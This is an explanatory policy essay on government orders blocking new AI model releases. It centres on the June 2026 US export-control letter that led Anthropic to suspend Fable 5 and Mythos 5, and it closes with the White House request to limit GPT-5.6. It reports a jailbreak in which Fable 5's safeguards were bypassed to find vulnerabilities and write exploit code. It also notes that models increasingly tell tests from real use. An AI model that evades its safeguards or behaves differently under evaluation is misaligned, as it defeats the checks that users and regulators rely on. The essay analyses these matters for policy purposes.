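# Orders forbidding the release of new AI models, and their precedents in aircraft groundings, clinical holds and bank restrictions

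## What an order against releasing a model is

A company that has finished a new artificial intelligence (AI) model usually decides when to release it to the public. A government that suspects the model is dangerous has to decide whether to stop the release, often before anyone can show how dangerous the model is. Waiting for proof could allow a serious attack, while acting on suspicion may keep a useful and harmless product from millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

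Testing before release reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A regulator should probably expect similar evidence, which neither demonstrates a danger nor rules it out.

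In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI developer Anthropic to switch off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Regulators in other fields have been making such decisions for longer. Aviation authorities ground aircraft types such as the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Food and Drug Administration puts drug trials on clinical hold, and bank supervisors forbid banks to launch new products.

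### Freezes and the measures that resemble them

A release freeze is a binding order that stops a developer from making a new model available, for a fixed time or until the developer meets a condition. The developer's older models may stay in service. "Release" means letting others use, study or modify the model, or build it into their own systems, so a freeze alone does not prevent the developer from training the model further or using it in-house.

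A withdrawal is an order to take back a product that people already use. The order on Fable 5 had this effect because it came three days after the launch. A freeze costs the developer future revenue, and customers keep using what they already had. A withdrawal also disrupts customers who have built the product into their own work, possibly overnight. But officials who order a withdrawal can look at what happened in real use, which they can't do before a release.

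Officials can also request a pause, in which the company accepts a delay or a limit without a formal order. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A company may legally refuse, but officials may be able to respond with an order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account that the Fable 5 order followed such a refusal. A request is also harder to challenge than an order, since it usually leaves no formal decision for a court to review.

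Under a licensing rule, nobody may release a covered model without prior approval, so the developer has to make the case for release. A freeze differs because the developer may go ahead unless the government intervenes. Proposals for AI licensing mostly concern "frontier" models. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* defines these as the most advanced of the general-purpose models trained on large datasets.

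*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, distinguished a licence to deploy a frontier model widely from a licence to develop one. The argument for licensing development was that control at release can come too late, because thieves may steal a model beforehand, and developers use their models internally and test them on a smaller scale well before launch. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a fuller scheme called "approval regulation", with checks on training a model, publishing it for download and offering access to it over the internet. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, before development began.

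The United States has no general licensing rule of this kind. An executive order of June 2, 2026 stated that its provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration's actions nonetheless amount to a de facto licensing regime. This seems right about the incentives, because a developer that fears an order has good reason to ask before launching. It fits the law less well, because a developer breaks no rule merely by launching without asking.

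Export controls can also have the effect of an order against release. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. Rozenshtein explains that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that has no licence and cannot separate foreign users from domestic ones may have to block all users, even though the letter formally imposes only a licensing requirement.

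A company can pay a fine and keep selling its product. California's SB 53, a bill on large AI developers, provides for a civil penalty for noncompliance, which the state's Attorney General enforces. Paying a fine does not lift an order against releasing a model, although a regulator may fine a company that ignores such an order.

### Weights, access and safeguards

How much an order can achieve depends on how people access the model. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control. Customers use the model over the internet, through an application such as a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Because customers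 never hold the weights, the developer can cut off their access within hours.

Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, a step that Bengio and colleagues stress is irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but determined people can find the weights elsewhere or may already have them. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix. Withdrawal can therefore end the use of a closed model but can do little about an open-weight one, so for open weights the order has to come before the release.

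The benefit of an order also depends on the models that rivals already offer. "Marginal risk" is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that holds for the dangerous ability in question, freezing one closed model may delay the ability's spread by only some months. They also warn that small additions accumulate, so a regulator who compares each model only with the one before it could allow a large increase in total risk.

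Safeguards are the measures developers use to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor for abnormal activity. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards, sometimes just by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers layer several safeguards so that the model is still protected if one fails. This has made attacks harder, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

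A jailbreak of a new model is, alone, weak evidence for an order against releasing it, since most models on the market have probably been jailbroken too. It matters more how reliably the jailbreak works, what it lets a user do, and whether the user could get the same help from another model.

### Freezing a product or freezing a firm

A regulator can act against one product or against the company behind it. A product-based freeze responds to a suspected fault in a particular product. On March 13, 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred US airlines from flying two Boeing models, the 737-8 and the 737-9, while Boeing's other aircraft kept flying (*Emergency Order of Prohibition*, 2019).

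A firm-based freeze bars a company with weak controls from taking on anything new until it has repaired them. One example is the Reserve Bank of India's *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited* (2024), in which the central bank ordered Kotak Mahindra, a commercial bank, to stop signing up new customers through its online and mobile channels and to stop issuing new credit cards. The bank could continue serving existing customers. The order was based on concerns from examinations of the bank's information technology for 2022 and 2023, not on a fault in the credit card as a product.

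The two kinds of freeze also end differently. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required corrective action on each existing US aircraft before it could return to service, along with new pilot training and maintenance work. The Reserve Bank of India lifted its restrictions on Kotak Mahindra after the bank took remedial measures and commissioned an outside audit to validate them.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the strongest case for looking at the firm in AI. It contrasts banks with drug makers. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The paper places frontier AI nearer to banking. A widely used model constantly faces new jailbreaks and other attacks, so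 its safety depends on continuous monitoring. Some dangers do not lie in any one model, such as when a developer guards a valuable algorithm badly or fails to notice a saboteur on its staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if a law applies only once a model shows dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A product-based freeze could have the same drawback, because a developer that finds and reports a flaw may bring the freeze on itself. Routine inspection of the whole firm would depend less on developers reporting flaws in their own models.

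I would not stretch their argument too far, though.

Their paper concerns which developers a law should cover and leaves open what the law should require of them. It therefore doesn't establish that a flaw in one model justifies stopping everything else the developer has planned. A firm-based freeze may also fail to address the immediate danger, since it typically leaves existing products running, including any that share the flaw.

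### Six questions for every case

Freezes in aviation, medicine, banking and AI rest on different laws, but the same six questions apply to each. Several of these questions reflect demands made by Rasser (2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* calls for any future US power over AI models to require written findings, strict time limits, proportionate remedies and court review, with the burden of proof on the government.

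1. Who may order it? The power may come from a statute that lawmakers wrote for the purpose, or officials may borrow one that lawmakers wrote for something else. Rasser separates the legal authority to act from the technical ability to evaluate a model, and thinks a government needs both.
2. On what evidence? An order may follow deaths, a failed inspection, a test result or a rival's tip. It matters whether anyone independent has checked the claim, and whether the company learns what the claim is.
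3. What does it cover? A freeze may reach one product, everything new from one firm, or only certain users. For a narrow jailbreak Rasser would require a patch and monitoring, and he would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.
4. How long does it last? Some orders carry an end date and others run until the regulator is satisfied. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order, with a written determination due within 30 days. If officials missed the deadline, the order would lapse.
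5. What lifts it? The lifting condition is what somebody must show, and to whom, before the freeze ends. A company that does not know the condition cannot plan to meet it.
6. Who can review it? A company may be able to appeal within the agency, go to court, or do neither. It also matters whether the order stays in force in the meantime. Under a proposal in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state order to halt a model would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

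### Three terms from US courts

US courts usually review an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act's arbitrary-and-capricious test, and may set aside a decision that fails it. Judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and rationally explained how the facts support its choice, not whether they would have made the same choice. An order without reasons is vulnerable, but a well-explained order based on thin evidence may survive, particularly on technical questions, where judges often give agencies some deference. Congress can exempt certain decisions from the test.

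A preliminary injunction is a court order that holds the situation in place while a lawsuit continues. A company that wants one against a freeze generally has to show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Lost sales alone often do not count as irreparable harm, but a threat to the survival of the business may. The public-interest requirement is harder to meet when the agency alleges a grave danger, because the judge has to weigh that danger before anyone has fully tested the evidence.

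A case becomes moot when it no longer presents a live dispute. If an agency lifts its freeze before the court rules, the judge may dismiss the lawsuit without deciding whether the freeze was lawful. The case may still go ahead if the agency lifted the freeze voluntarily and cannot show that it will not reimpose it, or if the dispute is too brief to litigate in time and likely to recur between the same parties. Otherwise, a freeze of a few weeks can end without a ruling on its legality, and the next company to receive such an order has no precedent to cite.

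## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The case for selling Fable 5 to the general public therefore depended on its safeguards.

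Before the launch, Anthropic's staff worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private testers, spending thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of the testers found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report, cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch. The sources are anonymous and the claim suits Anthropic. If it is true, the head of the department blocked a model within days that part of the department had cleared.

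Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Once they had done so, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to US officials, although the Financial Times understood that he raised broader concerns about frontier models and did not single out Anthropic.

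At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners in the United States and on its own staff. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

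Although the order's wording concerned foreigners, it removed the models from the whole market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this effect and knew that Anthropic could comply in no other way. This inference is reasonable because officials said they had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and a pause would have kept the models from Americans too.

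On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce lifted the export controls, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's letter contained almost no reasoning. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but gave no facts to support it. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* pointed out that he did not mention cybersecurity concerns. The public learned of the jailbreak from Anthropic, from officials speaking to reporters, and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, who posted the administration's account on X the next day.

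Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Amodei declined. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Rozenshtein quotes his description of the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

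Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, writing on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company also argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring the withdrawal of any model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

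The two accounts are probably compatible on the alleged refusal, although Krikorian wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they could not both be true. Officials may have described the flaw orally and demanded a fix, while Anthropic judged the flaw too small to justify pulling the product. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted it on the Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had hours to respond, whereas security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this type of issue takes weeks of research. If a company cannot produce a fix by the evening and will not withdraw its product in the meantime, officials may think it is refusing to cooperate.

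Accounts conflict on how much the jailbreak let a user do. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but it is thin. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that she concluded they concerned defensive security work, not mass exploitation of the model. This is one expert's reading of one document, though she had no evident stake in the dispute.

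Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the government's fullest defence a month later. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit within Commerce that tests frontier models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could still have thought the remaining risk too high, but Kessler did not give that explanation in the exchange that S&P Global described.

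### The comparable models that stayed on sale

In the weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a single vulnerability.

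Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result. The tests also address a narrower question than the one Sacks raised, because they show that other models could match the outputs in the report, but not how much further a determined user could have pushed the same bypass. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and reached only into a "safety margin". The company sets Fable 5 to refuse many probably harmless requests, so that a small breach of the safeguards releases something harmless first.

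If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because anyone could have got the same help from a model the order did not cover. It did not apply to OpenAI's models, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to extend it to other models with comparable cyber abilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities.

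In support, Krikorian cites an AISI simulation of a multi-step cyberattack, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. This is weak evidence, because a difference of one in ten attempts could easily be luck, and Mythos Preview was an earlier model than the one Commerce blocked.

The government had a possible reason to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5. A user who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards would have only GPT-5.5's own capabilities, while a large enough hole in Fable 5's safeguards would give a user something close to Mythos 5. The worst outcome of a jailbreak was therefore more serious for Fable 5, even if the two products looked equally capable in ordinary use. This argument works only if the bypass was broad or could easily have become broad, and the government published no evidence of either. It also doesn't explain why the order covered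 Mythos 5, whose users were vetted and had fewer safeguards to get past.

In an open letter on June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to end the restrictions. They argued that similar capability already existed elsewhere, and that the shutdown took tools away from defenders without removing the risk. These arguments are somewhat in tension, since defenders can also switch to a rival model. They are consistent if the jailbreak exposed only abilities that other models share, while Mythos 5 gave trusted defenders abilities that other models lack, which is roughly Anthropic's position.

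The harm to defenders over the 18 days is hard to estimate. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that a single release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. But he also reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, of which maintainers had patched 97. Given that backlog, a short interruption in finding new flaws probably did little damage, though losing a model that also helps with patching could have mattered more. Under the order, AISI also lost access to both models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and Gizmodo reported that Trump refused a British request for an exemption.

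### The legal basis for the letter

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its "is informed" letters usually concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce's earlier letters on chips covered dealings with specific parties in China that might be working on weapons of mass destruction, and that such letters often come before a broader public rule. Before this order, Commerce had never used such a letter to bar every foreign national from a product that previously needed no licence.

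Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, allowing lawyers to check the authorities he cited. The first was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, military intelligence work by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd, because the order covered everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, along with every entity incorporated abroad. That included Canadian programmers and the British government, which have no obvious link to the listed countries' military intelligence work.

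Commerce could base its argument on the word "diversion". A hostile intelligence service could open an account through a front company in a friendly country, so a ban limited to the listed countries might be easy to evade. But the same reasoning would support a worldwide ban on almost any useful product sold online, so Commerce would need to explain what military intelligence could do with these two models in particular. Lutnick did not explain this.

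His second authority was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a part of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Four members of the House of Representatives asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control and, if not, what authority allowed it to skip the process.

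Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global, he was contrasting "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. He may well be right about an ordinary letter under 744.22, but his answer doesn't obviously settle whether a review was needed under section 4817, which the House members had treated as a separate source of obligations. By citing both authorities, Lutnick may have taken on the procedural requirements of the more demanding one.

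### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even with valid authority to control the models, Commerce could require a licence only for something that counts as an export. The regulations treat two kinds of act as exports. One is sending or taking an item out of the country. The other, under the deemed-export rule in section 734.13(b), is releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as exporting it to that person's country. Under this rule, an engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California has exported them to China. The question is whether a foreign user who types a prompt and receives a reply has received a release of the model.

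Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, found the legal authority plausible and distinguished three things the government might be trying to control. Model weights fit that authority most easily, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would bar only the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw.

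The second possibility is the model's outputs. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for conducting cyberattacks is a controlled item. Instructions that help someone build such software might therefore qualify, whether a person or a model wrote them. The third possibility is any access to the running model, but Rozenshtein doubted that this would qualify. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if they already applied. Rozenshtein concluded that to defend a blanket ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep the dangerous outputs from foreign users.

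The Harvard Law Review essay rejects the argument from outputs as a defence of this particular order. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name. He did not mention outputs or identify a controlled item that those outputs would help anyone develop. Outputs not yet generated are also at most "potential access" to technology, which BIS stated in a 2016 rule is not a release. The essay compares access to the models with cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sees only the answer to a prompt, not the weights, architecture or source code.

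Commerce would most likely point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough access lets a rival reproduce the technology, access may amount to release. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of software that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that a programmer wrote. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a chatbot's answers.

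The essay's argument about the text of the order is stronger. The two analyses are also closer than they look, since Rozenshtein himself thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. His theory about outputs might support a future order that named the outputs and the controlled items, but it fits the order Lutnick signed poorly. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser whom Gizmodo quotes, went further and wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all."

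If he was right, Anthropic shut down far more than the law required. Few companies would have risked doing less with 90 minutes to decide and the threat of criminal penalties. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), read the government as having extended controls both to models and to providing access to them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

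The government's other legal options looked no stronger. Commerce could have put the models on its public list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that BIS rescinded under Trump in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) already cover some cloud services, but the act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

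### How the order ended

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the letter set no condition for ending the requirement itself. Officials then suggested different conditions. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could work on the patch but had no control over the government's work on its systems.

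Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the decision. The permission covered the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. So the more dangerous model, with the weaker safeguards, came back first. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model, because Anthropic could limit Mythos 5 to a list of known organisations but could not do that with a public product.

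Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks the main model from answering when a request looks harmful. It targets the behaviour in the Amazon report, and the older Opus 4.8 answers any request it blocks. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the information that occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

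The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and applies only to that one technique, so it doesn't show how Fable 5 would hold up against a different jailbreak. The fix also made the product somewhat worse, because the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. CAISI reportedly found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that verdict also covered the original safeguards, its researchers can hardly have thought the new classifier made an unsafe model safe. The classifier may have mattered more because it gave officials a reason to cite when they lifted the order.

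Anthropic also gave broader undertakings. Some built on work that it was already doing with the government:

- For models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, designated officials will get earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
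- It will set up dedicated teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These undertakings go well beyond the suspected flaw in one product that prompted the order. Lutnick seems to have given them weight, because he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in his June 26 letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes this passage without further detail. So the freeze ended partly because of promises about how the firm would handle future products. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what would happen if it broke them.

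The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much effort it takes to weaponise, and how easily others could discover it. An agreed scale would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the administration were arguing about severity. Officials would still have to decide what score justifies a withdrawal, and they may not want the companies they regulate to write the scale.

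The end of the order did not fully restore the conditions of June 11. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls on both models, but added in the same post that it was still coordinating with officials on widening access to Mythos 5 among its Glasswing partners. S&P Global later described the outcome as a partial reversal. For Mythos 5, at least, something closer to a requested pause seems to have replaced the binding order.

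### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the order in court. It called the affair a misunderstanding, and by late June it was publicly thanking the administration for working to resolve it. A lawsuit might have taken longer than the talks, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued instead. The San Jose company, which builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed its complaint on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, DC. Legion is American, but its developers include Canadian nationals who work from Canada. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also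 argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

Its description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" closely follows the test for such an injunction. Legion argued that it could never regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension, which is plausible for a young company in a fast-moving market. But the comparable-models argument would have hurt Legion here, since the government could have asked why it didn't switch to GPT-5.5 for a few weeks. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced another obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts actions taken under it from that law's provisions on judicial review. Legion probably had a better chance of winning by showing that Commerce had gone beyond the export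 statute.

No court ruled on the order, so Commerce can make the same legal argument again. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its case after the government rescinded the order. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

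Congress pressed for explanations but could not lift the order on its own. In the House letter of June 18, members of both parties asked twelve questions. They asked about the order's legal authority, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, and under what criteria the restriction would end. They requested a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order.

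Kessler testified to the committee in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a company's models if it skips the voluntary pre-release review in the June executive order, and that companies are aware of this. A developer would therefore be rash to treat that review as wholly voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policy increasingly comes in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, though such standards would be of little help to Anthropic, which was restricted before they existed.

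### Was it retaliation?

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion after the June order by boasting on X that his department had already kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever", and that every passing day proved it right. The administration also left rival models alone, which looked like further evidence.

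The administration denied any connection, and Sacks wrote that earlier disagreements with the Pentagon were not the reason for the order. Reece (2026) responded "Maybe", but added that mistrust between the parties surely influenced the decision. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. Commerce also lifted the controls after 18 days, a short time if they were meant as punishment, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that same month. These facts suggest that officials were really concerned about cyber abilities. But because OpenAI received a request rather than an order, they don't show that officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

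Courts have examined the government's other measures against Anthropic, though not the June order. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Earlier in the case she had blocked enforcement of Trump's directive that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic. In a separate case over a different rule, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The August ruling makes the suspicion about the June order more credible, since it concerns the same administration and the same company within a few months. But the June order came from a different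 department, which gave different reasons.

Commerce could have addressed much of the suspicion with little effort. Just Security suggested that it publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it, and how likely other companies' models were to have the same weakness. Developers with rival models on the market would have wanted to know the last of these as much as Anthropic did.

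## The limited release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce acted against Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models early. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before that framework existed, but the White House still asked the company to withhold the model from most customers.

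### Executive Order 14409

Three departments lead the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They have to consult Commerce, which doesn't lead even though its CAISI unit tests frontier models. A May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

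The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures each model's cyber capabilities. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, but officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn that its model is over the threshold without learning where the threshold is.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would normally have the model for some time first, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, BGR reports, while some industry officials had pushed for 14.

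Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but section 5 limits how much this protects developers. It preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws, so the Fable 5 letter did not contradict the order. It also gives no one the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to section 3(c).

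The agencies finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials briefed a few invited firms and told them the framework would stay private. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

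### How OpenAI limited GPT-5.6

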